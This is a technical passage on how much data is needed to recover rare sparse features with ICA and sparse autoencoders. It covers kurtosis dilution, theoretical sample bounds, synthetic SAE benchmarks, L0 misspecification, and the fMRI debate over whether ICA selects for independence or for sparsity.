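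## How much data rare features need

Identifiability assumes unlimited data. In a finite sample, rarity helps recovery by raising a feature's excess kurtosis, but hurts it by reducing the number of tokens on which the feature appears. Let N be the number of activations in the sample. As before, m is the number of dimensions and n the number of features.

### Counting firings

The symmetric three-valued feature from the introduction has an excess kurtosis of 1/q − 3, where q is the fraction of tokens on which it fires (is non-zero). If it fires on one token in 1,000, its excess kurtosis is 997 and a sample of a million tokens contains about 1,000 firings. If it fires on one token in a million, its excess kurtosis is 999,997, but the same sample contains one firing on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

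Suppose a layer had 24,576 features of the second kind. About 9,000 of them would never fire in a million tokens, so no method could find them in that sample. In ten million tokens, we would expect only one never to fire. But a single firing is not enough to identify a feature, because one odd activation could also come from noise or an unusual combination of common features. Only repeated firings along the same line show that there is a feature.

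Estimating a feature's kurtosis accurately takes many firings, even when the kurtosis is high. Even if we observed the feature in isolation, F firings in N tokens would give a sample kurtosis of about N/F − 3. The count F varies by about √(Nq) around its mean Nq, so the relative error is about 1/√(Nq). With 1,000 expected firings, the error is about 3%, whatever the kurtosis. For the one-in-a-million feature, the estimate from a million tokens is about 999,997 if it fires once and 499,997 if it fires twice.

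### Dilution

In practice, we observe a feature only together with everything else that lies along its direction. Suppose that the feature supplies a share r of the variance along that direction and that the remainder is Gaussian. After scaling to variance 1, the projection is

y = √r · s + √(1 − r) · g,

where s is the feature with variance 1 and g is an independent standard Gaussian. The fourth cumulant of g is zero, so the two cumulant rules give

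kurt(y) = r² kurt(s).

For a feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens, kurt(s) is 497. The projection's kurtosis is about 5 at r = 0.1, but only 0.05 at r = 0.01.

Whether 0.05 is detectable depends on the sampling error. For a Gaussian variable, the sample excess kurtosis has a standard deviation of about √(24/N). The 24 is the variance of z⁴ − 6z² + 3 for a standard Gaussian z. The fourth power alone has variance 96, but dividing by the estimated variance removes 72 of it. The error is 0.049 with 10,000 tokens, about as large as the signal at r = 0.01, and falls to 0.0049 with a million tokens, about a tenth of the signal.

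So far r has been fixed while the firing rate varied. This is unrealistic, because a rarer feature would have to take larger values when it fires to keep the same share of the variance. Suppose instead that the remainder has standard deviation 1 and the feature equals +5 or −5 whenever it fires.

| Firing rate | Firings in a million tokens | Kurtosis of the feature | Share r | Kurtosis of the projection | Projection kurtosis in standard errors |
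|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 97 | 0.20 | 3.9 | 792 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 997 | 0.024 | 0.59 | 121 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9,997 | 0.0025 | 0.062 | 13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99,997 | 0.00025 | 0.0062 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 999,997 | 0.000025 | 0.0006 | 0.13 |

As the firing rate q falls, the feature's own kurtosis grows like 1/q, but r² shrinks like q², so the kurtosis of the projection falls in proportion to q. A feature that is ten times rarer therefore needs about a hundred times as many tokens to stand out by the same number of standard errors.

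For the rarest features, counting extreme values is more sensitive than measuring kurtosis. In a million tokens, a standard Gaussian exceeds 5 in absolute value about 0.6 times. The one-in-100,000 feature adds about five such values, which is noticeable even though its kurtosis is not. This is one reason to use a threshold, as an SAE does with its ReLU and bias. But counting extreme values works only if the direction is already known.

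Superposition also limits r. In whitened data without noise, a feature's largest share along any direction is the squared length of its whitened dictionary column. These squared lengths add up to m, so their average is m/n. For 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, the average is 1/32, so a feature with kurtosis 497 would typically contribute 497/32² = 0.49 to the kurtosis along its own direction. If all the features had this kurtosis and equal shares, the kurtosis averaged over all directions would be about 0.06.

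### Testing one direction and searching all of them

The standard error √(24/N) applies to a direction chosen before looking at the data. Testing many such directions requires little more data, because even among 24,576 of them, the largest error due to chance is typically about four standard errors.

A search over all directions is much harder because it can fit a direction to the noise. A whitened activation in m dimensions has length about √m. If we choose the direction of one particular activation, that activation's projection is about √m, so it alone adds about m²/N to the average fourth power over N activations. In 768 dimensions, this is 589,824/N.

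| Tokens | Error in a direction fixed in advance | Spurious kurtosis along a single activation |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0049 | 0.59 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0015 | 0.059 |

With 100,000 tokens, a test in the right direction would detect both of the diluted features above, with kurtosis 5 and 0.05. But a search for the highest kurtosis would rank the direction of an arbitrary token above either of them. Even with ten million tokens, it would rank such a direction above the weaker feature. We can expose these false peaks by searching for a direction in one half of the sample and measuring its kurtosis in the other half, which wasn't used to choose it. This does not help the search find the right direction, though.

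Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, prove that the problem affects every algorithm that maximises the sample kurtosis. They consider whitened, noiseless data with as many independent features as dimensions. If N is below a constant times m², then with high probability the sample kurtosis differs from the true kurtosis by at least 4 in some direction. When N is much smaller than m², the direction that maximises the sample kurtosis is nearly orthogonal to every feature, so better optimisation would not help.

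The data still contain enough information. Auddy and Yuan show that a sample of order m/ε² is necessary and sufficient for estimating all the directions with error ε, measured as the sine of the angle. Their estimator replaces the plain average of fourth powers with one that limits the influence of extreme values. However, it computes this average for every direction in a grid of up to 9ᵐ, which is more than 10⁷³² for m = 768.

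### What efficient algorithms can reach

Practical algorithms seem to need a sample that grows like m² instead of m. Auddy and Yuan prove this for estimators that are polynomials in the data of degree at most a constant times log m, a class that researchers often use as a stand-in for efficient algorithms. These estimators fail if N is below a constant times m²/(log m)¹⁰. This bound describes how the required sample grows with m, but it can't be used to estimate how much data a particular layer needs. At m = 768, (log m)¹⁰ is about 170 million, so m²/(log m)¹⁰ is less than one.

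Auddy and Yuan also give an efficient method, FastICA with a better starting point, that succeeds with a constant times m² samples. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.12 with the nearest feature direction, and finding a substantially better one by chance would take exponentially many attempts. They estimate the fourth cumulants, combine them with random weights into an m × m matrix, and take its leading singular vector. They repeat this at least on the order of m² times and start from the vector with the largest singular value. About log m FastICA steps then reduce the error to order √(m/N), the best possible rate.

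These theorems assume that each feature's kurtosis lies between fixed positive bounds and that a moment of order slightly above eight is bounded. For our three-valued feature, the eighth moment is 1/q³, or 125 million at q = 0.002. The constants in the theorems may therefore be very large for rare features, and the theorems do not cover what happens as features become rarer.

An earlier result appears to contradict the m² barrier. Vempala and Xiao (2014), in *Max vs Min*, state that a polynomial-time algorithm needs a number of samples that is linear in m, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm works as follows:

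1. Whiten the data and draw a random vector u with independent Gaussian entries of variance σ².
2. Compute a covariance matrix in which each activation x has the complex weight exp(iuᵀx). With unlimited data, its eigenvectors are the feature directions.
3. Sort the eigenvalues, find the largest gap between neighbours, and split the eigenvectors into the two groups on either side.
4. Repeat the procedure within each group until every group contains one direction.

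The third step reduces the amount of data needed. Separating all the eigenvectors at once requires every gap between eigenvalues to exceed the sampling error, and the smallest gap among m random eigenvalues is of order 1/m². The largest gap shrinks only logarithmically with m.

The sample bound is proportional to m·K₀²M⁴/(Δ⁶ε²), times log⁷ m, where K₀√m bounds the length of the feature vector, M bounds the fifth absolute moments, and Δ is a lower bound on the absolute fourth cumulants. For equally rare three-valued features, M⁴ and Δ⁶ both grow like 1/q⁶ and cancel, which leaves K₀² = 1/q. The bound is then proportional to m/q, so the required number of firings per feature does not depend on how rare the features are. The bound is useless as a practical estimate because the theorem covers only very small errors, and for m = 768 and q = 0.002 the stated factors multiply to more than 10³² samples.

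The conflict may arise because the lower bound covers only low-degree polynomials, whereas Vempala and Xiao's algorithm uses exponential weights and repeated splits. There is also reason to doubt the linear rate. The algorithm divides by the average of exp(iuᵀx), which is about exp(−σ²m/2), and a sample estimates this average with an error of about 1/√N. The theorem lets σ shrink only logarithmically with m, so for large enough m the sampling error exceeds the average unless N grows exponentially. Choosing σ near 1/√m avoids this, but the eigenvalues then differ by only about 1/m. Since the error of the matrix is about √(m/N), N would have to be around m³. It is therefore safer to take m² as the best established rate for efficient algorithms.

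### FastICA from a random start

Ordinary FastICA needs more than order m² samples. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) study data with one non-Gaussian direction and Gaussian noise in all others, whitened so that PCA cannot identify the direction. They prove that a single FastICA step from a random start recovers the direction if N is of order m⁴. If N grows more slowly than m⁴, the overlap between the estimate and the true direction after that step goes to zero as m increases.

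In the kurtosis version, the fourth power comes from comparing the signal with the sampling error. A random direction has an overlap of about 1/√m with the feature. FastICA cubes this overlap and multiplies it by the kurtosis k, which gives a signal of about k/m^(3/2). Sampling adds an error of about 1/√N in each of m coordinates, so the error vector has length of about √(m/N). The signal exceeds the error only when N is above m⁴/k², up to a constant. Strong non-Gaussianity therefore reduces the number of samples needed, but if dilution halves k, that number quadruples.

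Ricci and colleagues find that online stochastic gradient descent, which processes one new activation per step, needs only about m³ activations. Averaging the loss over directions at some distance from the current one can reduce this to m², because the averaged loss is less flat near a random start. This reduction occurs with kurtosis as the contrast, but not with the more robust standard contrasts.

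| Method | Order of N | For m = 768, constants and logarithms ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | m | 768 |
| FastICA with a better start, or gradient descent on the averaged kurtosis | m² | 590,000 |
| Online gradient descent | m³ | 453 million |
| FastICA from a random start | m⁴ | 348 billion |

Real data can require fewer samples. On patches of ImageNet photographs, Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA made no progress with 2m samples but improved from the first steps with 2m², well below m⁴. They attribute this to the strong non-Gaussianity of images. Their measurements give some support to this explanation, but it is tentative because the estimates of non-Gaussianity converged slowly as the patches grew.

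Another shortcut is to run FastICA on only the leading principal components, often the top quarter. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt prove in *Reduce and Conquer* that, in a model with a suitable subspace, this recovers the most non-Gaussian direction with a number of samples linear in m. However, the reduction may discard rare features. The one-in-100,000 feature in the earlier table raises the variance along its direction by only 0.025%, so it barely affects whether PCA keeps that direction.

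### Sparse features in an overcomplete dictionary

With more features than dimensions, sparsity can reduce the amount of data needed. Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin (2018), in *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods*, assume independent features that are usually zero and otherwise Gaussian, with K of the n active on average. Up to logarithmic factors, their method needs

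N ≈ max{Kn, K²n²/m³}.

For n = 24,576, m = 768 and K = 32, this is about 790,000 activations, and each feature would fire about K² = 1,024 times. If all features were always active, the same formula would give about 800 million activations. This is consistent with the dilution calculation, which made one feature rarer against a fixed background. Here all the features become rarer together, so they also interfere less with each other.

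The guarantee requires the feature directions to be spread out, roughly as random directions are, and the algorithm to start with an estimate fairly close to each direction. Without such a start, the running time that Anandkumar and colleagues give for features that are not sparse grows like n to a power of order (n/m)². This is 1,024 in the example, which makes the computation infeasible. Some error also remains with unlimited data, because the true directions are not exact fixed points of the algorithm unless they are orthogonal. Up to logarithmic factors, this error is of order √(n/m³), which is 0.7% in the example.

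### Ten equally spaced features in a plane

An identifiable dictionary can still require an extreme amount of data if its directions are arranged unfavourably. Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, place n independent features in a plane along equally spaced lines. They assume that the number of features, their distribution, the spacing and the length of the columns are known, so the only unknown is the angle by which all the columns are rotated together.

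With ten features, the lines are 18° apart. The excess kurtosis is 4 for each feature and 0.6 for every projection of the data. About 600 observations are enough to distinguish a projection from a Gaussian by three standard errors. But estimating the rotation to within 4.5° with at least 75% probability, whatever the true angle, takes at least about 60 million observations.

The reason is the same cancellation as in the example with three features in a plane. With n features, all cumulants below order 2n are identical for every rotation, so with ten features the first cumulants that differ between rotations are of order 20. The bound also applies to methods that don't use cumulants. Xiao and colleagues compare the full distributions for two rotations 9° apart. The squared Hellinger distance between them, which is the integral of the squared difference between the square roots of the densities,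 is 4.1 × 10⁻⁹. No estimator can reliably tell them apart with far fewer than 1/(4.1 × 10⁻⁹), or about 240 million, samples.

They also construct an estimator whose sample size is within a factor of 256 of the lower bound. It averages a wave in the angle of each observation, weighted by the observation's distance from the origin. The distance alone gives no information about the rotation, but the wave can change sign with distance, so without the weights the contributions could cancel. The required sample grows exponentially with the number of features, eventually by a factor of between about 4.6 and about 10.7 for each additional feature.

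This bound does not directly apply to sparse features. Suppose each of the ten features is exactly zero 99% of the time and there is no noise. In 1,000 observations, about 91 have exactly one active feature, and these points lie on the ten lines. We could read the directions off a scatter plot even though the cumulants below order 20 still contain no information about them. Xiao and colleagues extend part of their analysis to other distributions, but they assume a condition that exactly sparse features do not satisfy. Gaussian noise would blur the lines, and if it were large compared with the gaps between them, the directions could again be hard to recover.

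If the directions are spaced slightly unevenly in a known way, the covariance matrix can reveal the rotation, but the required sample grows as the spacing becomes more even. If the spacing is unknown, the bound still holds for the worst case, though some arrangements may need less data. In the polygons that Elhage and colleagues found, the features are sparse and each plane holds far fewer than ten directions.

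## Experiments on artificial data with known features

Real networks come with no list of true features, so nobody can check directly whether a method has recovered them. With artificial data, an experimenter chooses a dictionary A, draws feature values s from a known distribution, computes activations x = As, and gives the algorithm only x. The experimenter then compares the learned columns with those of A. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes this as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when activations are sparse sums of fixed directions is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is weaker evidence about how a method will perform on real networks, since their activations may violate conditions that the artificial data satisfy.

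### Scoring a learned dictionary

The usual score is the cosine similarity between a learned column and a planted feature, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The learned columns come in arbitrary order, so the experimenter must first match them to the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest cosine between each planted feature and any learned column. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair columns and features one to one to maximize the total similarity, then average over the pairs.

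The two scores differ when features share a nearest column. In the earlier example with two features 60° apart, PCA returned the horizontal and vertical axes. The horizontal axis has a cosine of 0.87 with both features, so the nearest-column score is 0.87 even though neither component matches a feature. One-to-one pairing assigns the vertical axis to one of the features, with a cosine of 0.5, so the average score is 0.68.

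Either score should also be compared with the score expected by chance. If we draw 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and then one more, the highest cosine between the new direction and the others is typically about 0.35. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.15. Even at a cosine of 0.8, two directions are 37° apart.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In an early experiment, *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with an ℓ₁ penalty on artificial data containing about two sparse features per dimension. With a suitable penalty and enough latents, the learned dictionary contained close matches for the true feature directions. SAEs for language models followed soon afterwards, but they often have 32 or more latents per dimension.

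Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery at that higher ratio. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features, each active independently of the others. They drew the value of each active feature from a log-normal distribution with median 1. In the constant setting, every feature is active on 0.625% of inputs. In the variable setting, the features' probabilities of being active are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000. Both settings average about 20 active features per input.

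Four types of SAE received these data, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones:

- TopK keeps the 20 largest latents on every input and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so the number per input can vary around 20.
- JumpReLU sets each latent to zero if it falls below a learned threshold.
- Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

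In the constant setting, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none of the features, even though they reached an explained variance of about 0.67 (1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean). For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data. In the variable setting, all four types had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%.

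The features are identifiable even where the SAEs failed to recover them. They are independent and non-Gaussian, and no two directions are parallel, so the theorem of Eriksson and Koivunen applies. In 100 dimensions, the fourth cumulants alone determine up to about 44,000 generic directions. TopK's success in the constant setting also confirms that the sample contained enough information. Training led the other three SAEs to a wrong dictionary even though they had the right number of latents and the right average sparsity.

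It is less clear why TopK did better. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the hard limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. That is plausible, but a fixed limit is slightly wrong for these data because the number of active features varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK can accommodate this variation.

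The test is also harsh because its features interfere heavily. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference along the direction of an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about 0.5, while an active feature typically contributes 1. Interference alone would therefore give about 70 of the 3,180 inactive features an inner product with the activation greater than 1. A one-pass encoder would struggle to pick the right latents even if it started from the true dictionary. Interference depends on the number of active features per dimension, which is 0.2 here. It is 0.07 for the main SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues train on the language model Gemma-2-2B, if those SAEs have roughly the right number of active latents. The experiment matches such SAEs in latents per dimension but is probably harder.

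### Reconstruction without recovery

A large dictionary can exceed an explained variance of 0.67 without containing a single correct column. For example, we can reconstruct an activation from 3,200 random directions, unrelated to the planted ones, by repeatedly choosing the direction closest to the remaining error. Each chosen direction has a cosine of about 0.35 with that error, so each step removes about 12% of the squared error. By this rough estimate, the random dictionary explains about 90% of the variance after 20 steps. An SAE's encoder cannot search this well, but the calculation shows why good reconstruction with a large dictionary is weak evidence that its columns are correct.

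The explanation is partly different in the variable setting, where the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. With firing probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features and still represent most of those active on a typical input. Learning the rest would reduce squared error only slightly, which is a problem if the features of interest are rare. Rarity caused the same problem for sample kurtosis.

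Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, where they could not measure recovery. Instead, they compared the scores of fully trained SAEs with those of SAEs whose learning they had restricted. One control fixed the decoder's columns at random directions. Another let each column move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single latent predicts a concept, and causal editing measures whether changing latents alters one attribute in the model's output without disturbing others.

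| Decoder columns | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The middle row is the most striking but not the most informative, because its control allows a good deal of feature learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in 2,304 dimensions, there is practically no chance that any random start has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature direction. But a column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that start. Random starts in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so each column could still turn substantially towards a real one.

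Fixing the columns is a cleaner control. In the last row, the columns are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix as the activations, so the choice of directions uses only second-order information. These SAEs are much worse at reconstruction and worse at causal editing, but nearly as good at probing. A high probing score is poor evidence that a dictionary has the right columns. The encoder in this control still learns from the activations, which may explain part of its success.

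### Correlated features and hierarchies

Independent features simplify theory but are unlikely in language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger artificial data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Firing probabilities fall from 0.4 to 0.0005 following a power law. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does, as "dog" might require "animal". Children of the same parent never fire together. The data set also includes random correlations between the firings of features.

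A child feature that never fires without its parent breaks ICA's independence assumption. As with the dog and animal features earlier, this dependence also violates the conditions on which features occur together in both Garfinkle and Hillar's work and that of Chen and colleagues. No theorem discussed so far guarantees a unique dictionary for these data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, on the grounds that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. Even an SAE with a perfect score therefore has no latent for three quarters of the features. They trained five types of SAE on 200 million samples each, and none recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs matched the planted directions best but reconstructed poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the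 next, reconstructed well without learning the planted features. This agrees with the estimate for a random dictionary above, where a better search made up for wrong columns.

The ranking of SAE types is not settled, however. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last. Its average nearest-match cosine was 0.31 with 20 active latents and 0.38 with 100, compared with 0.64 and 0.83 for TopK. The two studies used different training settings and different scores, and either could account for the reversal. In both studies, explained variance did not predict recovery. In Korznikov and colleagues' study, BatchTopK with 100 active latents and TopK with 20 explained similar shares of the variance (89% and 90%), but their average cosines were 0.49 and 0.64.

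Researchers comparing SAEs on language models cannot compute these cosines, so they use substitute measures. Chanin (May 2026) checked several of these measures against planted features in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He trained 35 SAEs of five types and seven sparsity levels on the SynthSAEBench data, then compared their ranking on each measure with their ranking by matched cosine.

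Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a concept, correlated best with recovery. The concepts here were planted features or logical combinations of them. The rank correlation was 0.82 with 16 latents and combinations that included features beyond the 4,096 most frequent. It was only 0.49 for single features among those 4,096, because nearly every SAE scored above 0.99. The same SAEs had average matched cosines of 0.56 to 0.79, so a classifier can detect a feature almost perfectly from latents whose directions are, on average, far from the planted ones.

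Two other measures did worse. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents most important to one concept and checks that classifiers for related concepts still work. At its standard setting, its rank correlation with recovery was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal starts from a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, and measures how much switching off latents for one of them corrects it. Its correlation with recovery was 0.65 with 10 latents switched off, but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, an artificial SAE with perfect directions and feature values scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

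In automated interpretation, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent fires. Chanin could not test this measure on artificial data, because artificial features have no meaning in words. This measure, the closest to what people want from an SAE, therefore remains unchecked against known features.

### Setting the sparsity too low

The experimenter chooses L0, the number of active latents per input, before or during training. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when L0 differs from the true number of active features. The features in their data are correlated but have orthogonal directions, so there is no superposition to complicate the result.

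In the smallest experiment, five features in 20 dimensions each fire with probability 0.4, so two are active on average. The first is positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 failed to do so, even though training started from the correct dictionary. The latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative.

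A simplified calculation explains the signs. Suppose two orthogonal features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.3, and the SAE can represent only the first. The squared error is lowest if the first feature's latent also adds the best linear prediction of the second. The slope of that prediction is the covariance divided by the variance, which is 0.3, so the column changes from a₁ to a₁ + 0.3a₂. This removes 9% of the second feature's variance from the error. With a correlation of −0.3 the column becomes a₁ − 0.3a₂, and with no correlation it stays at a₁. The distortion depends only on the covariance, so when latents are scarce, minimising squared error makes a sparse dictionary reflect second-order structure, much as it leads PCA to return the sum of two features.

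A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An L0 of 11 again gave the correct dictionary. An L0 of 5 affected every latent, while an L0 of 18 mixed some features but left many latents correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features and limited to the same L0. Selecting the SAE with the lower error would therefore reject the correct dictionary. They also prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when the L0 is below its true value.

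Correlation alone did no harm in these experiments, which is consistent with the uniqueness theorems that do not require independence. The assumption that failed was the sparsity condition in Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which requires K columns to be enough to represent every activation exactly. This is generally impossible when K is set below the true L0.

Correcting an L0 limit that starts too low may not help. When the L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training, many latents remained wrong, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 led to the correct features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose finding the right L0 without knowing the features by choosing the value at which the learned columns have the smallest average absolute cosine with each other. In their artificial data, this minimum was at the true L0, as one would expect when the planted directions are orthogonal. It would be a less reliable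 guide if the true directions had positive cosines with each other.

### Directions that lean together

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, planted such directions deliberately. They built 1,024 columns in 256 dimensions, each a mixture of a random direction of its own and one direction v that all columns share:

dⱼ ∝ √(1 − ρ) uⱼ + √ρ v.

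The typical cosine between two columns is about ρ. Exactly 16 features are active on each input, with values between 1 and 3.

At ρ = 0, all the SAE types tested worked reasonably well by the available measures. At ρ = 0.9, where two columns are typically 26° apart, 97.7% of the latents in a TopK SAE with 16 active latents were dead (they never fired). That left about 24 live latents for 1,024 features. The proposed alternative, an adaptive elastic net, penalises frequently active latents less and adds a penalty on squared latent values. It reduced the share of dead latents to 41%.

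The planted dictionary is still unique in principle. No two columns are parallel, and any 32 of these randomly generated columns are almost certainly linearly independent, so the spark condition holds. However, the feature directions are not nearly orthogonal. Chen and colleagues need near-orthogonality for their SAE theorem, and Anandkumar and colleagues make a similar assumption for their tensor method.

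The shared direction v also distorts the reconstruction score. Every active feature adds to an activation's component along v, so the sum of the feature values determines the size of that component. Under the planted distribution, v accounts for about 41% of the variance when ρ = 0.9. The TopK SAE explained 47% and the alternative 51% at a similar sparsity, which is only modestly better than v alone.

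The lower number of dead latents that Chaudhry and colleagues report is weak evidence of better recovery, because a live latent need not match a planted feature and they don't report cosine similarities between matched latents and features. They also trained TopK without the additional loss that practitioners normally use to revive dead latents, so the 97.7% figure probably overstates the problem of dead latents for SAEs in ordinary use.

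### Does ICA find independent components or sparse ones?

A similar disagreement about artificial data arose in brain imaging. Researchers use ICA to separate a series of functional MRI scans into maps of brain activity, treating each voxel (a small volume of the brain) as one sample. In their critique, *Independent component analysis for brain functional MRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued that FastICA and Infomax, the two most common algorithms, succeed because the maps are sparse.

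Their evidence came from constructed maps, each with an active region against a background. They could vary sparsity and independence separately by changing the size and overlap of the regions. The algorithms separated small regions well even when the maps were dependent, and did poorly on some maps that were independent but had larger active regions. Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does indeed select for maximal independence*, arguing that the experiments did not prove the claim and that the failures came from a mismatch between the maps' distributions and those the algorithms assume.

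Simplified versions of the two kinds of example, with maps that equal 1 in the active region and 0 elsewhere, help to judge the exchange. In the first example, two small regions each cover 2% of the voxels and never overlap. The maps are only slightly dependent. Their mutual information, which is zero only for independent variables, is 0.0004, compared with 0.17 for the sum and difference of the maps. An algorithm that optimized only for independence would therefore also return something very close to the original maps, so success on such an example cannot show that an algorithm prefers sparsity.

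For independent maps with larger regions, the statistics change with size:

| Share of voxels in the active region | Excess kurtosis | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 21% | 0 | 1.4 |
| 30% | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| 50% | −2 | 0 |

At 21%, the maps have almost the same kurtosis as a Gaussian, so the kurtosis contrast cannot separate them, although they are independent and far from Gaussian. Log cosh is not much better, averaging 0.367 on such a map and 0.375 on a Gaussian. The third cumulant would separate the maps easily. This supports Calhoun and colleagues, because changing the contrast removes the failure without any change in sparsity.

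The last row is the most useful because independence and sparsity lead to different answers there. Two independent maps whose regions each cover half the voxels take the values +1 and −1 after centring and scaling. Their sum and difference are the mutually exclusive pair from the earlier example, which are sparser than the original maps but dependent on each other.

As before, FastICA's kurtosis contrast selects the independent maps, which contradicts the claim that FastICA selects sparsity. Infomax instead selects the sparser, dependent pair, so Daubechies and colleagues are right about that algorithm's behaviour. Infomax is equivalent to maximum likelihood with an assumed density for the components, and its basic form assumes a density with heavier tails than a Gaussian. With the density proportional to 1/cosh z, it minimises the average of log cosh z, which is 0.434 for the independent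 maps and 0.389 for the sparser pair.

Neither title therefore describes both algorithms. Comon's theorem concerns independence, but an algorithm optimises a particular contrast, and one that assumes a heavy-tailed density can favour sparse components. Versions of Infomax that adapt the density to the data can avoid this bias. When features are rare and nearly independent, like the two small regions, sparsity and independence favour almost the same directions, so the choice between them hardly affects the result.

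## How far real embeddings and activations depart from a Gaussian

ICA can recover features from real activations only if the activations are non-Gaussian. Most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian even when the data are not, so a bell-shaped histogram of activations along an arbitrary direction is no evidence against sparse features.

### Why most projections look Gaussian

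Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that most projections are approximately Gaussian if, roughly, the data have many dimensions, most data points have about the same length, and most pairs of points are nearly orthogonal. If the lengths vary, most projections instead resemble a scale mixture, a Gaussian whose variance differs from point to point. According to *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011), these conditions are essentially necessary as well as sufficient. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) extends the result to projections onto several dimensions. A scatter plot along two random directions can therefore show a round cloud even if the same data form a cross along two feature directions.

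Suppose each axis of a 768-dimensional space carries one independent three-valued feature of variance 1. By the cumulant rules, a projection onto a unit vector with weights wⱼ has Σ wⱼ⁴ times the excess kurtosis of one feature. For a random direction in m dimensions, this sum averages 3/(m + 2), so the projection here has on average 0.0039 times the excess kurtosis of one feature.

| Inputs on which a feature is active | Features active per input | Excess kurtosis along a feature | Average along a random direction |
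|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 4% | 31 | 22 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 7.7 | 97 | 0.38 |
| 0.2% | 1.5 | 497 | 1.9 |

In the first two rows, a histogram along a typical direction is indistinguishable by eye from a Gaussian. In the last row, an input has only one or two active features, and often none, so the lengths vary too much for the theorem to apply.

For whitened data, the average excess kurtosis over all directions depends only on these lengths. It equals

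3 · ( E‖x‖⁴ / (m(m + 2)) − 1 ).

If all whitened activations in m dimensions had the same length, their excess kurtosis, averaged over all projection directions, would be −6/(m + 2), or −0.008 for m = 768, however sparse the features were. The kurtosis of a typical projection therefore gives information about how much the lengths vary and almost none about the features.

Data are Gaussian only if every projection of them is Gaussian. *Projection pursuit for discrete data* (2008) concludes that the interesting projections are those far from Gaussian. Projection pursuit is the search for such projections, and ICA is a version of it.

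### Kurtosis across coordinates and across tokens

Studies of neural networks report two different quantities as kurtosis. In a table of activations with one row per token and one column per coordinate, the first is the kurtosis of the numbers in one row, which describes how a single activation spreads over the coordinates. The second is the kurtosis, across tokens, of the activations' projections onto a chosen direction. The theorems about ICA concern only the second.

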